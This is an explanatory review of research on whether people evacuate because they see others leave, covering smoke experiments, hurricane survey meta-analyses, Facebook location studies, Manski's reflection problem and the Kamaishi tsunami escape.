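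Grace disagrees, citing a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment that included an alarm. A woman on her own got up to investigate, while people surrounded by actors stayed where they were. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do and privately grew more nervous. Several seem to have assumed that somebody would come and lead them out if it mattered. Grace also collected a month of Twitter posts about people ignoring alarms, but these show only that it happens, not how often, since people rarely post about leaving a building normally.

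Kinateder and Warren's results are better evidence on this point than films and posts. Their alarm was loud and flashing, and 91 per cent of people in the real room recognised it as a fire alarm. Even so, eight of the 25 people who were alone ignored it, as did 22 of the 25 whose companion stayed and carried on working. The alarm evidently did not make leaving feel acceptable to most people in the second group. But the experiment had no version without an alarm, so it can't show how much the alarm helped.

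Grace thinks alarms probably do help in a more modest way, by giving people a reason for leaving that they can defend if questioned. This would explain why an alarm might be enough for a person who already wants to go but not for one who sees no sign of trouble. It is also a reason to tell people what has happened and what to do, which a bell can't do. *Technical Note 1827*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on 162 sources to advise building managers on how to write, test and deliver emergency messages.

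### Unannounced evacuations

Laboratory experiments usually put one participant with one or two others, while unannounced evacuations of public buildings show how people behave in a crowd when they came for some other reason. Nilsson and Johansson (2009) analysed unannounced cinema evacuations in *Social influence during the initial phase of a fire evacuation*. They measured how long people took to recognise the alarm and then to start moving, and looked for signs that people were influenced by those around them. Social influence seemed to be stronger when the alarm was unclear or uninformative, and between people sitting close together.

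Both findings would be expected if people use others' behaviour as evidence, since someone who doesn't know what a noise means can learn more from the person in the next seat than someone who does. But the researchers didn't choose who would get up first in the cinema, so other explanations are harder to rule out than in an experiment with actors. People in neighbouring seats hear the same sound and are about the same distance from the exit, and friends usually sit together. A person in the middle of a row also has to wait until the people between them and the aisle get up.

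In a larger test, Galea, Deere and colleagues (2017) staged an unannounced evacuation of 1,200 people near the end of a live performance at the Marlowe Theatre in Kent. They report in *Evacuation Response Behaviour of Occupants in a Large Theatre* that how quickly people responded depended on how close they were to an exit aisle, and they contrast this with other published work. If a similar effect was present in the cinema, some of the apparent influence between neighbours could have come from where they were sitting.

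The threat was clearer in a road tunnel test described by Frantzich, Nilsson and colleagues. In November 2006, 29 people driving through the Göta tunnel in Gothenburg had to stop at a simulated accident in which a car was supposedly on fire. They hadn't been told what would happen. Several drivers began to leave before the alarm, which started two and a half minutes after the first car stopped. The researchers concluded that other people's behaviour was important in both the decision to leave and the choice of exit. Nilsson, Johansson and Frantzich (2009) appear to report the same test in *Evacuation experiment in a road tunnel*, where they say that participants thought they were in a study of driving behaviour and encountered both cars and smoke. The early departures suggest that people who can see a crash and smoke don't need an alarm to act, though with 29 people the test can't show how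 many would have left if nobody else had.

### Delay in real fires

People also delay in real fires, although it is hard to say how much their companions influence them. Grace discusses a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester that killed ten people, all of them in the restaurant. Some diners reportedly hoped to finish their meals, and staff had to drag others out. One explanation is that they didn't want to leave without paying, though Grace isn't sure how well supported this is. The victims died close to the fire escape, so they had probably tried to get out in the end. The diners' reluctance may reflect the habits of eating in a restaurant as much as the sight of others staying at their tables.

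In the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001, many people who had felt a plane hit their building still collected belongings, made phone calls or asked colleagues what had happened before heading for the stairs. Sociologists describe similar behaviour, which they call milling, after hurricane warnings, but over a much longer time. Survivors' accounts can't show whether colleagues delayed them or got them moving sooner, because everyone in an office was exposed to the same noise, smoke and announcements. Even the effect of perceived danger is uncertain. Kinateder and Warren cite two studies of the attacks that reached seemingly contradictory results about it.

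### When the danger is obvious

People may pay less attention to calm companions once they are sure that the danger is real, which is the strongest reason to doubt that these experiments apply to serious disasters. An experiment reported in the British Psychological Society's magazine, *The Psychologist*, tested this using a man who became violent towards a woman. When he was small and thin, half of the participants who were alone went to help her, but only 6 per cent of those sitting with someone posing as another participant did so. When he was large and strong, 44 per cent of those who were alone and 40 per cent of those with a companion went to help.

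*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011), a review of many such studies, found the same tendency across 105 results from more than 7,700 participants. On average, having other people present reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect. The reduction was smaller in dangerous emergencies, when the bystanders weren't strangers, and when they were real participants rather than actors told to do nothing. Fischer and colleagues suggest that danger weakens the effect because people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly, and because a companion can be welcome as physical support. The second reason makes sense for someone about to confront a violent man, but much less for someone deciding whether to leave a building.

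Severe danger alone doesn't seem to be enough to make people leave. The waiting room at Columbia filled with so much smoke that students were coughing, yet most of those who were with others stayed. They had already decided that the smoke was harmless, and more of it didn't change their minds. Companions probably lose their influence when people can no longer explain the danger away, which can happen early with a car on fire and very late with a flood forecast.

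Conditions in the experiments also differed greatly from those in a threatened home. Most participants were young adults among strangers, whereas people facing a hurricane usually decide with their families and know at least some of their neighbours. Fischer and colleagues' result for bystanders who weren't strangers suggests that a calm friend may hold people back less than a calm stranger, at least when someone else needs help. Participants also lost almost nothing by leaving, so seeing one companion leave might persuade far fewer people to evacuate a town than to walk out of a laboratory.

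Virtual reality lets researchers stage worse dangers without hurting anyone, but participants know they are safe. Kinateder and Warren found that fewer people left the virtual room than the real one, and they warn that effects may be smaller in virtual reality than in real life. Terfurth, Burkard and Gerhold (2025), in *Evacuation Behaviour in Crowded Virtual Environment*, note that virtual environments differ widely in realism and in how they create stress. They are unsure how far the results apply to real evacuations, especially those of large outdoor events.

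## Surveys and location data from real evacuations

Researchers can't control what people's neighbours do in a real hurricane, so they usually ask residents afterwards what they saw and whether they left. Earl Baker reviewed 15 such studies from 1960 to 1990, covering 12 hurricanes. He concluded that seeing neighbours leave and seeing businesses close generally predicted evacuation well, as did official notices, living in a mobile home and living close to the water.

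### Pooling the hurricane surveys

*Who Leaves and Who Stays* (Huang, Lindell and Prater, 2016) later pooled the statistical results of 38 studies of how people responded to real hurricane warnings and 11 of what people expected to do in a hypothetical hurricane. Other people's behaviour was among the most consistent predictors of evacuation. An earlier version in Huang's thesis, with 35 studies of real hurricanes and 11 of hypothetical ones, gives figures for each factor.

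To pool the studies, Huang first expressed each result as a correlation between evacuating and some other factor. A correlation of 0 means the two are unrelated, and 1 means they always go together. Some studies reported correlations, but others gave only odds ratios or test statistics. For example, a study of 400 households that reported only a chi-squared statistic of 40 would become a correlation of √(40/400), or 0.32. Huang then averaged the correlations, giving more weight to larger studies.

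| Factor (real hurricanes only) | Studies | Pooled correlation with evacuating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official warnings | 16 | 0.36 | 0.31 to 0.42 |
| Seeing peers leave | 8 | 0.32 | 0.24 to 0.40 |
| Seeing businesses close | 2 | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.28 |
| Seeing storm conditions | 2 | 0.17 | 0.09 to 0.25 |
| Relying on peers for information | 9 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Relying on news media | 13 | 0.03 | −0.06 to 0.13 |
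| Relying on local authorities | 6 | 0.02 | −0.06 to 0.11 |

If half of the households in a town saw their neighbours leave, and half of all households evacuated, a correlation of 0.32 would mean that 66 per cent of those who saw neighbours leave evacuated, compared with 34 per cent of those who didn't. For official warnings, the figures would be 68 and 32 per cent. Neighbours' departures predict evacuation almost as well as official warnings do, and chance could easily explain the difference. The figure for businesses closing is much less reliable, because it comes from two studies with 1,069 respondents in total. Huang's rule of thumb was that a pooled result needs at least six studies.

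All eight studies of seeing peers leave found a positive relationship with evacuation, with correlations between 0.24 and 0.49. The five that reported plain correlations averaged 0.35. Including the other three, which reported regression results that controlled for other factors, lowered the average to 0.32, so those three must average about 0.28. Controlling for other factors therefore seems to have weakened the relationship only a little.

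The intervals in the table are wider than usual for a meta-analysis because Huang's formula uses the sampling error of one average-sized study. However, the results of the eight studies also differ by more than sampling error would explain, so the relationship is probably stronger in some hurricanes than in others. *Factors Associated with Hurricane Evacuation* (2021), a later meta-analysis of 36 studies published between 1999 and 2018, noted that findings on why people evacuate had been inconsistent. It used random-effects models, which allow the true strength of a relationship to vary from study to study.

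Studies of hypothetical hurricanes give quite different results from studies of real ones for some factors. The correlation between official warnings and evacuation was 0.36 in real hurricanes but 0.15 in hypothetical ones, while the correlation for the storm's intensity was 0.07 in real hurricanes and 0.31 in hypothetical ones. One likely reason is that people surveyed about a real hurricane all faced the same storm, whereas a questionnaire can describe a weak hurricane to one person and a strong one to another. None of the hypothetical studies that Huang pooled measured the effect of seeing peers leave, so we can't tell whether people overstate or understate how much they would follow their neighbours.

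Nearly all of this evidence comes from hurricanes in the United States. The systematic review by Thompson, Garfin and Silver covered other hazards too, but according to Evidence Aid's *Predictors for evacuation prior to disasters caused by natural hazards* (2024), 71 of the review's 83 articles were American and most concerned hurricanes or cyclones. The hurricane correlations are a poor guide to wildfires because a hurricane forecast usually gives people days to watch their neighbours, while a wildfire can leave them only hours, and they may see the smoke for themselves.

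### Watching neighbours and asking them

The table includes two measures of peer influence. Seeing peers leave has a correlation of 0.32 with evacuating, but relying on peers for information has a correlation of only 0.11, and seven of the nine studies of reliance found no statistically significant relationship. This makes sense, because a household that relies on its friends for information may hear that they are staying and decide to stay too. The difference is larger for official information, where receiving a warning has a correlation of 0.36 with evacuating but relying on the authorities has a correlation of only 0.02.

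When surveys ask directly, most people say they don't rely on information from peers to decide whether to evacuate. Huang notes that the pooled correlation of 0.11 conflicts with this. People may not know what influenced them, as was the case with the students who sat through the smoke and said they had paid little attention to one another. Answers also depend on what the survey asks. In a 2011 survey of evacuation intentions in South Carolina, 52 per cent of respondents said they would likely evacuate if they saw peers leaving.

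People's reports of their own behaviour also suggest that peers matter more to them than they admit. Huang analysed surveys of households that faced Hurricanes Katrina and Rita in 2005. The surveys asked how often people had consulted each source of information in the three days before landfall. On average they consulted friends, relatives, neighbours or co-workers a little more than three or four times a day, and local authorities less than once or twice a day. Both storms changed course late, and Huang thinks local officials lacked the staff to warn so many people, who then turned to whatever sources they could reach.

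People who often consulted one source also tended to consult the others often. The correlation of 0.11 may therefore partly reflect worried households, which consult many sources and are more likely to leave anyway. In the Katrina and Rita surveys, contact with peers correlated at 0.13 with evacuating, but it no longer reliably predicted evacuation once Huang allowed for other factors.

Peers may matter most when there is no official instruction. *Factors Affecting Hurricane Evacuation Intentions* (2015) compared people who imagined having seen a forecast with people who imagined receiving an evacuation order. In the forecast group, people who relied on personal sources were more inclined to leave, while in the order group it was people who relied on public sources. In the unannounced cinema evacuations, social influence also seemed stronger when the alarm was unclear. The hurricane study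 measured only stated intentions, however.

### What explained leaving before Katrina and Rita

Huang used the Katrina and Rita surveys to test how seeing others leave might affect a household's decision to evacuate. Researchers at Texas A&M University had posted questionnaires to households in two Louisiana parishes and seven Texas counties three to four months after the storms. About 40 per cent replied, giving 270 usable responses for Katrina and 1,007 for Rita. Eighty-three per cent of these households had evacuated.

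Huang hypothesised that cues influence evacuation in stages. Seeing neighbours leave or the weather worsen should make people think the storm is more threatening. They should then expect more harm to themselves and their property, which should make them leave. He measured social cues by averaging two answers, one about businesses closing and one about peers evacuating, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

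The results for environmental cues roughly matched his prediction. People who gave more weight to these cues expected a more threatening storm and more severe wind impacts, which included wind damage, injuries, and disruption to jobs and services. People who expected severe wind impacts were more likely to leave.

The results for social cues didn't fit the hypothesis. On their own, social cues had a correlation of 0.21 with evacuating, but this almost disappeared when Huang put all the factors into one regression. Each extra point on the social cues scale then multiplied the odds of leaving by 1.02 (margin of error about 0.84 to 1.24), compared with 2.19 for each extra point on the official warnings scale. Social cues also didn't reliably predict how threatening people expected the storm to be or how much harm they expected from it.

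But people who gave more weight to social cues were more likely to expect the storm to arrive quickly and to worry about the difficulties of leaving, such as traffic accidents, expense and looters. People with either expectation were less likely to evacuate. Huang suggests that a severe storm makes many households leave, which leads people to expect worse problems on the way out. He also thinks households may have stayed because they feared a fast-moving hurricane would catch them on the road.

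Multiplying Huang's coefficients along each of these routes gives a rough estimate of the total effect. An extra point for social cues lowers the odds of leaving by about a tenth, because worries about traffic and timing outweigh a slight rise in expected wind impacts. An extra point for environmental cues raises the odds by about 6 per cent. Both effects are small, and the calculation assumes that people formed these expectations in the order in Huang's model, which he acknowledges a single survey can't confirm.

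Neighbours may still have had some influence despite these results. People who gave weight to social cues also tended to give weight to official warnings (correlation 0.57), so Huang thinks the simple link between social cues and evacuating may be spurious. But seeing a street empty could make a household take an evacuation order seriously, and the order's estimated effect in the regression would then include some of the neighbours' influence. The sample also included only about 220 households that stayed, which makes small effects hard to detect.

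The survey also asked to what extent respondents had considered peers evacuating when deciding, not how many neighbours they had seen leave. A man who watched every other household on his street leave, thought they were overreacting and stayed could truthfully have answered "not at all", while a woman who left after seeing one packed car might have answered "to a very great extent". This wording could produce a positive correlation between the answers and evacuation even if those who left and those who stayed had seen the same number of neighbours leave.

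Counting the departures each household saw would make neighbours look less influential than they were, because households that leave early have less time to see others go. According to Huang (2025), coastal Texas residents left on average 46 hours before Rita's landfall, with a standard deviation of nearly 16 hours. Somebody who stayed to the end could therefore have seen two days of departures that the earliest evacuees missed. To avoid this bias, researchers would also need to record when each household saw each departure.

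### Facebook's location records

Location data don't depend on people remembering whether and when they left. In *How Social Ties Influence Hurricane Evacuation Behavior* (2018), Metaxa-Kakavouli, Maas and Aldrich used Facebook's records to study Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria, which struck the United States and Puerto Rico in 2017. They identified users who lived in areas around places with a mandatory evacuation order or a state of emergency. They counted a user as having evacuated if, from the day officials first reported that the area would need to evacuate to the day the hurricane arrived, the user was on average at least 50 miles from their home city.

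| Hurricane | Facebook users | Evacuated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey | 103,388 | 8,788 | 8.5% |
| Irma | 779,636 | 60,032 | 7.7% |
| Maria | 35,492 | 2,496 | 7.0% |

The three groups add up to about 919,000 people, although the paper's abstract gives over 1.5 million. In a few cities, nearly 40 per cent of users left.

These rates are far below the 83 per cent in Huang's surveys, partly because Huang's respondents only had to report that they had evacuated, not that they had gone 50 miles. Many of them also lived in places under evacuation orders, and Rita came a month after Katrina had killed more than 1,800 people. Metaxa-Kakavouli and colleagues deliberately included people who weren't under an order because earlier research had found that orders had relatively little effect on people's decisions, although Huang's pooled correlation of 0.36 suggests otherwise. Metaxa-Kakavouli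 and colleagues allowed for differences between cities, but within each city they couldn't distinguish residents of the evacuation zone from people on higher ground.

The researchers tested whether different kinds of social ties were associated with evacuating. They used a person's number of friends, and the share of those friends who were also friends with each other, as signs of close ties. They used a large number of friends of friends as a sign of looser ties, and following politicians' pages as a sign of ties to people in authority. For each hurricane, they ran one regression with all of these measures, along with age, gender, home city and Facebook activity.

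In Harvey and Irma, people with the most friends were less likely to leave, with odds about 60 per cent of those for people with the fewest friends. If 8 in 100 people with few friends left, about 5 in 100 of those with many friends would have. In Irma, people whose friends knew one another also had somewhat lower odds of leaving, 85 per cent of the odds for people with the least connected friends. People with the most friends of friends had twice the odds of leaving in Harvey, and three and a half times the odds in Irma, compared with people who had the fewest. People who followed more than two politicians were about a third more likely to leave in all three hurricanes. Most of the other results for Maria were unclear, because fewer people evacuated and they had to fly off an island.

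The evidence about close ties is weaker than these figures suggest. The number of Facebook friends is a doubtful measure of close ties, and the researchers note that others have used it to measure loose ones. The regression also compared people with similar numbers of friends of friends. If two people can each reach 20,000 friends of friends, one through 200 friends and the other through 1,000, the second person's friends must have fewer friends each or more friends in common, which would fit someone who knows many people in one town. Without that control, people with many friends might have been no less likely to leave than anyone else. Whether a person's friends know each other is a more direct measure of a close-knit circle, and it had a smaller effect that was clear only in Irma.

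### How close ties could keep people at home

Close ties could keep people at home, because relatives and good friends nearby can help board up the windows, share a generator or check on an elderly parent. *Evacuation behavior measured during an evacuation order* surveyed people while they were evacuating from Hurricane Irma and, soon after the storm, people who had stayed. It asked how dependable, dense and diverse their social connections were. Metaxa-Kakavouli and colleagues quote a finding, apparently from this survey, that people who felt they had more practical support tended not to evacuate because they were comfortable with the help available locally.

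Looser ties, by contrast, can give people somewhere to go. A Miami family with a cousin in Atlanta can stay there instead of paying for a hotel or going to a shelter. Metaxa-Kakavouli and colleagues suggest that wider networks also bring different information. A friend elsewhere who has been through a hurricane might urge a person to leave, while friends on the same street see the same local conditions and may all have decided that the forecast is exaggerated.

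Family members can also keep one another from evacuating, because they often decide together. Facebook users aged 13 to 17 left at about the same rate as those aged 35 to 44, who were less likely to leave than older and younger adults. The researchers think the rates match because parents and children leave or stay together. If a couple won't leave without a grandmother, and she won't leave without her sister, the sister's reluctance can keep all three households at home.

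Part of the result could come from how the researchers defined evacuation. A person with many local friends might spend the hurricane with one of them, 15 miles inland. That could be a sensible way to escape a storm surge, but the researchers would count this person as having stayed in their Facebook data. Metaxa-Kakavouli and colleagues recognise that they could study only longer journeys. If short moves explain the pattern, people with many local friends should evacuate at about the same rate as everyone else once researchers use a distance of, say, 5 miles.

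Close ties may also make people do whatever their friends are doing. Fewer than one in ten Facebook users travelled 50 miles, so most people with close local friends would have seen those friends stay. In places such as the Texas coast before Rita, where nearly everyone left, the same ties could have led people to leave. This might help explain why some earlier studies found that people with stronger networks were less likely to evacuate, while others found that strong ties to friends and family raised evacuation rates. If so, people with close ties should be less likely than others to leave cities where few people evacuate, but more likely to leave cities where many do.

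Metaxa-Kakavouli and colleagues' analysis didn't include whether a person's friends evacuated, which they list as a limitation, along with leaving out people's incomes and how many friends they had outside the danger zone. Their results therefore concern the kinds of network people had, and are little evidence of whether seeing friends leave made them leave too. Facebook's data could in principle show whether people tended to leave soon after their friends did, since they included users' friendships and daily locations. But friends in the same town would be facing the same hurricane, so they might leave at similar times without influencing each other.

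## Telling peer influence apart from shared danger

It is hard to separate friends' influence from the effect of a shared hurricane, and the same difficulty arises in almost any comparison between a person and a group. Manski (1993) called it the reflection problem in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*. Suppose a researcher knows how everyone behaved and wants to find out whether a group's average behaviour influences its members. The average is made up of the members' own behaviour, so the two move together whatever the cause. Manski compared this to seeing a person and their mirror image move almost simultaneously. Someone who didn't know how mirrors work couldn't tell from the movements which one caused the other.

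If most households on a street leave, there are three broad explanations. They may have influenced each other. They may have shared circumstances, such as low ground or the same evacuation order. Or similar people may live near each other, for instance retired couples with cars and savings, who would have left early wherever they lived. Manski groups the last two as "correlated effects" because neither involves influence. He also points out that people can respond to what their neighbours are like as well as to what they do. A family living among retired sailors might take storm surges more seriously even if the sailors always stay.

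### A town where nobody influences anybody

Shared danger alone can produce a strong link between neighbours' decisions to evacuate. Suppose half the streets in a town are in high danger, where 80 per cent of households leave, and half are in low danger, where 20 per cent leave. Each household decides without regard to what its neighbours do. If we sample 500 households from each kind of street and pair each with a neighbour on the same street, then on average 68 per cent of those whose neighbour leaves will also leave, compared with 32 per cent of those whose neighbour stays.

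| | High-danger streets | Low-danger streets | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households whose neighbour left | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Of these, households that left too | 320 | 20 | 340 (68%) |
| Households whose neighbour stayed | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Of these, households that left | 80 | 80 | 160 (32%) |

The neighbour's departure has no effect, but it reveals what kind of street this probably is. Of the 500 households whose neighbour left, 400 are in high danger, and 80 per cent of those leave. The other 100 are in low danger, and 20 per cent of those leave. That makes 320 + 20 = 340, or 68 per cent. Where the neighbour stayed, the sum is 80 + 80 = 160, or 32 per cent. When half of all households leave, the correlation is simply the difference between these two shares:

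0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36

This is slightly higher than the pooled correlation of 0.32 between seeing peers leave and evacuating in real hurricanes. The hurricane surveys could therefore have found that correlation even if households had paid no attention to one another.

If researchers knew which streets were in danger, they could compare households within each kind of street, and the false link between neighbours' decisions would disappear. In practice, their maps are imperfect. If a map put one street in ten in the wrong category, then among the streets marked as high danger, 78 per cent of households would leave if their neighbour left and 62 per cent if the neighbour stayed, a correlation of 0.17. About half of the false link would remain after controlling for danger, and it would look like the influence of neighbours. In real hurricanes, the link seems to weaken only a little when researchers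 control for other factors, but this is not strong evidence that neighbours influence each other.

### What outcomes can't reveal

Manski's result goes further than the familiar warning about hidden causes. Even a researcher who knows that influence is the only complication may be unable to measure it. In the simplest model that Manski (1991) analysed in a draft of the article, a person's behaviour depends partly on the group's average and partly on the person's own circumstances. For a street where everyone faces the same danger, this means

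*R = D + bR*

where *R* is the share that leaves, *D* is the share that would leave if nobody influenced anybody, and *b* is the strength of the influence. If 80 per cent of a street leaves, then *b* could be 0 and *D* 80 per cent. But *b* could equally be 0.5 and *D* 40 per cent, since 40 + 0.5 × 80 = 80. On a street where 20 per cent leave, a *b* of 0.5 would go with a *D* of 10 per cent. No amount of data on how many people left each street would show which is right.

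The difference matters when planning an evacuation. Suppose officials provide buses that would by themselves get another 10 per cent of households out of the low-danger street. Without peer influence, the share leaving rises from 20 to 30 per cent. If *b* is 0.5, those departures prompt others and the share rises to 40 per cent. Manski makes the same point about tutoring, which helps pupils who aren't tutored only if their achievement rises with that of their schoolmates.

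Researchers also often don't know whom a household pays attention to, which makes the problem harder. In *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions*, Manski showed that comparing individuals with the average of any group they belong to always gives a one-for-one relationship. On a street where 80 per cent of households leave, the average rate of leaving is 80 per cent by definition. The same is true if researchers group households by the first letter of their surname, so the comparison can't disprove a claim that households whose surnames begin with B influence one another.

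According to Manski, researchers can separate peer influence from shared danger by relating each household's decision to what its neighbours did a little earlier, but only if they already know the right delay. A household might respond to a neighbour's departure within the hour or only after a night's sleep, and in the meantime the forecast may have changed for everybody.

### Memory and missing times

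Surveys can also make neighbours look more influential than they were. People who left may remember their neighbours' departures better than people who stayed do, because those departures are part of how they explain their decision.

Researchers can reduce this problem by questioning people earlier. *Collecting longitudinal perishable social science observations* describes a method for repeatedly questioning the same people as a hurricane approaches, used for Laura and Marco in 2020, Henri in 2021 and Ian in 2022. People's perceptions and behaviour changed as the storms did, which is a reason to distrust a single answer given months later about what someone thought "before the storm". Asking at the time improves the record of what people saw, but the danger they share could still explain why they act alike.

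Surveys also rarely establish who left first. Suppose one household leaves at 9 a.m. and the household next door leaves at noon, after watching it go. Both later report that they saw peers evacuating, the first because it passed loaded cars on the road out. Only the second could have been following its neighbour, but both answers add equally to the correlation. Huang noted in 2025 that researchers had given departure times relatively little attention.

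### Asking people what they would do

Smoke and alarm experiments avoid the reflection problem by using actors. Researchers cannot instruct half a town to leave before a hurricane, so they describe a hypothetical danger, vary what other people in the scenario do, and ask participants how they would respond.

Borowski and Stathopoulos (2022), in *Protection or Peril of Following the Crowd in a Pandemic-Concurrent Flood Evacuation*, presented hypothetical evacuation scenarios to 586 people in six American states at high risk of flooding. Respondents first named up to five people they expected to support them in a flood. They then imagined having two hours to leave an area with a five-mile radius, and chose between three shared or private rides and staying at home. Each scenario gave the cost and length of the rides and the percentage of the respondent's own contacts who had picked each option.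 The researchers varied all of these, so a contact's supposed choice did not depend on where that contact really lived.

The results are in dollars. When the warning rated the flood threat as low, having all of one's contacts stay instead of none was worth $271 towards staying. This is a large effect for the study, in which regarding COVID-19 as a major health risk was worth $219 towards staying. The effect of contacts fell to $44 at a moderate threat and to minus $77 at an extreme threat, where contacts who stayed no longer made staying more attractive.

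Borowski and Stathopoulos conclude that serious warnings seem to override the influence of other people, which fits the idea that people stop relying on others once the danger is clear. But they list no separate effect for the threat level itself. The estimated influence of contacts may therefore partly reflect people's greater willingness to leave a worse flood regardless of what others did, and that influence may have fallen less than it appears to. The survey also took place in the summer of 2020, when traveling with other people carried a risk of infection, and respondents tended to avoid rides that their contacts had chosen.

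Scenario experiments can also contradict field observations. In western Colorado, owners who have cleared flammable vegetation around their homes tend to have neighbours who have done the same. In *Risk interdependency, social norms, and wildfire mitigation*, Dickinson, Brenkert-Smith and colleagues (2020) ran an online experiment with homeowners in the region, varying the state of the neighbouring properties. Participants were less likely to clear their own land when more of their neighbours had sparse vegetation. They seemed to think their neighbours' clearing protected them too, which reduced the need for their own.

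The experiment doesn't prove that the pattern on real streets comes from shared circumstances. The neighbours in it were anonymous, and Dickinson and colleagues think that social pressure from people one knows could outweigh the sense of being protected. Evacuation also differs from clearing brush, because a neighbour who evacuates does nothing to protect the house next door from flooding. Still, the researchers couldn't have predicted even the direction of the experimental result from the earlier correlations.

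### Do people do what they say?

Randomized scenarios show what causes an answer on a questionnaire, but the same thing may not cause a family to leave, a limit Borowski and Stathopoulos acknowledge in their study. A respondent who chooses to leave on a screen doesn't have to find the cat, persuade a grandmother or decide whether to lose a day's pay.

Some evidence suggests that simulations capture part of what people do. *Dynamic Simulation as an Approach to Understanding Hurricane Risk Response* (Meyer, Broad and colleagues, 2013) describes Stormview, a web-based simulation in which a hurricane approaches while participants follow the media, hear their neighbours' opinions and say what precautions they intend to take. Meyer said in *Understanding human nature when mother nature wreaks havoc* (2013) that his team had also surveyed people as real hurricanes neared the coast, and that behaviour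 in the simulation mirrored theirs. In both, people relied heavily on television and surprisingly little on friends for advice. This seems to conflict with the Katrina and Rita surveys, in which households reported consulting their peers several times a day. People may talk to friends often without regarding it as taking advice.

A match in where people get their information doesn't show that a neighbour's departure would influence them as much in a real storm as in a simulated one. Studies of hypothetical hurricanes seem to understate how much official warnings matter, so they could misjudge the influence of neighbours as well.

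A more direct test would be to ask people before the hurricane season the percentage chance that they would leave if none, half or all of their neighbours had gone, and then record what they did when a storm came. Manski concluded that economists' traditional hostility to questions about expectations was poorly founded, and reported that people give coherent and useful answers when asked for probabilities.

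### Randomised information and distant friends

Some researchers have measured influence on decisions with real money at stake, mostly decisions to buy insurance. One of the cleanest designs is an experiment in rural China that offered a new kind of weather insurance to about 5,300 rice-growing households in 185 villages. The researchers chose at random which farmers to teach about it intensively, then looked at whether those farmers' friends bought it. People whose friends had been taught were more likely to buy it, and because the teaching was assigned at random, neither bad weather nor similar farms can explain the difference. The estimate does depend on the researchers having recorded friendships accurately.

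They also varied what farmers learnt about other people's purchases. Friends influenced purchases mainly by passing on knowledge of the product, rather than through copying. But *Social Networks and the Decision to Insure*, a version of this study, adds that revealing what other villagers had decided could have a large effect on purchases. Knowledge may have mattered more than copying partly because farmers didn't ordinarily find out what their friends had decided. In an evacuation, by contrast, people can easily see their neighbours' loaded cars.

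*Social interactions and households' flood insurance decisions* (Hu, 2022) is an observational study that used records of individual insurance transactions to examine households whose friends lived far away. When those friends were exposed to a flood, or to a campaign promoting flood insurance, the households bought 1 to 5 per cent more flood insurance, or 10 to 50 extra policies for every 1,000 they would otherwise have bought.

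The estimate rests on the assumption that a distant flood or campaign affects local households only through their friends. This is plausible, since a flood in another state doesn't raise the risk at home. But if the flood makes the national news, people with friends in the flooded city, some of whom used to live there themselves, may follow the coverage more closely than others and respond to that rather than to their friends. This is probably less of a problem for the campaigns, because a local insurance drive seldom makes the news elsewhere.

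Even if the assumption holds, the cause in Hu's study is something that happened to a friend, not the sight of a friend taking precautions. Later work supports this reading. Veigel (2026), in *Temporal Dynamics of Social Media Impact on Flood Insurance Take-Up*, attributes Hu's result to the spread of information and attention. Xu, who studied flood insurance and Facebook connections, told the Illinois News Bureau that people see pictures of flooding in their feeds and think it could happen to them too. Here friends influence people through evidence of danger, with little room for embarrassment or imitation. Flood insurance is also a purchase that people can make at leisure.

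### What is missing for evacuation

Phone records can show who left first, so they are an obvious source for studying influence in a real evacuation. *Social homophily predicts evacuation destination choice and long-term displacement decisions* (2025) used them to track people after the Marshall Fire in Colorado. Homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves, helped predict where people went and whether they moved in the longer term. But the researchers couldn't see whether these people had been in contact, and families with similar incomes may head for similar places because they can afford similar rents.

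In a laboratory experiment, researchers can establish what a person knew before deciding, though nobody is in danger. In *Measuring and Modeling Behavioral Decision Dynamics in Collective Evacuation*, participants in a simulated disaster learnt what their neighbours in a network had decided and how much space remained in a virtual shelter, and the researchers monitored how they gathered this information.

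We have found no credible causal estimate of how much neighbours' departures affect a household's decision in a real evacuation. Hu's approach might be adapted to produce one.

Researchers could compare households on the same street outside the evacuation zone, some with friends in a town that has been ordered to evacuate and others with friends in towns that haven't. If the first group left more often, shared danger on their street couldn't explain the difference. One flaw in this design is that friends who have been ordered out need somewhere to sleep, so a household expecting them has a good reason to stay home.

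## The 2011 tsunami in Japan and the Kamaishi schools

On 11 March 2011, after a magnitude 9.0 earthquake, pupils at a junior high school in Kamaishi, on Japan's north-east coast, ran for higher ground. Children from the primary school next door followed them. About half an hour after the earthquake, a tsunami flooded both schools up to the third floor, but the children who had run were ahead of it. Journalists called this the "miracle of Kamaishi". People apparently left because they saw others leave, with only minutes to decide.

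### From the schoolyard to the hill

The two schools stood side by side near the mouth of the Unosumai River, a few hundred metres from the sea. According to Morimoto and Tsuchiya (2017), in *The Tsunami History and Disaster Prevention Learned by the Children who Survived the Disaster*, the hazard map put both outside the area expected to flood in a tsunami.

The earthquake struck at 2:46 p.m., when lessons at the junior high school had finished and pupils were in classrooms or at after-school clubs. The principal was out. The vice-principal, Yoko Murakami, tried to order an evacuation over the loudspeakers, but the power had failed. According to the fullest timeline, in the legal scholar Shigeru Toriyabe's *The Miracle and Tragedy of Kamaishi in the Great East Japan Earthquake* (2018), members of the football club were already running and shouting that a tsunami was coming when Murakami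 looked out at the yard. In drills, pupils lined up for a roll call before leaving, but Murakami skipped this and told those who had gathered to lead the way.

At 3 p.m. the primary pupils were still indoors, on the third floor. They then left too, and about 15 minutes later both schools had reached the first refuge, a group home for elderly people. Toriyabe puts it 1 kilometre from the schools, though other accounts say 700 or 500 metres. Part of the cliff behind it had collapsed, so they continued to a care home about 500 metres further up the road. When they saw the tsunami coming, they ran again, up a steeper slope, to a stone merchant's yard another 500 metres away.

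The water flooded the first refuge and stopped just short of the second. Sankei News' *Miracles of Kamaishi as a result of following 'Three principles of evacuation'* (2011) reported a margin of about 30 seconds at the first refuge. Shin Saito, an English teacher who ran with the pupils, told The Japan Times that they would have died if they had left ten minutes later.

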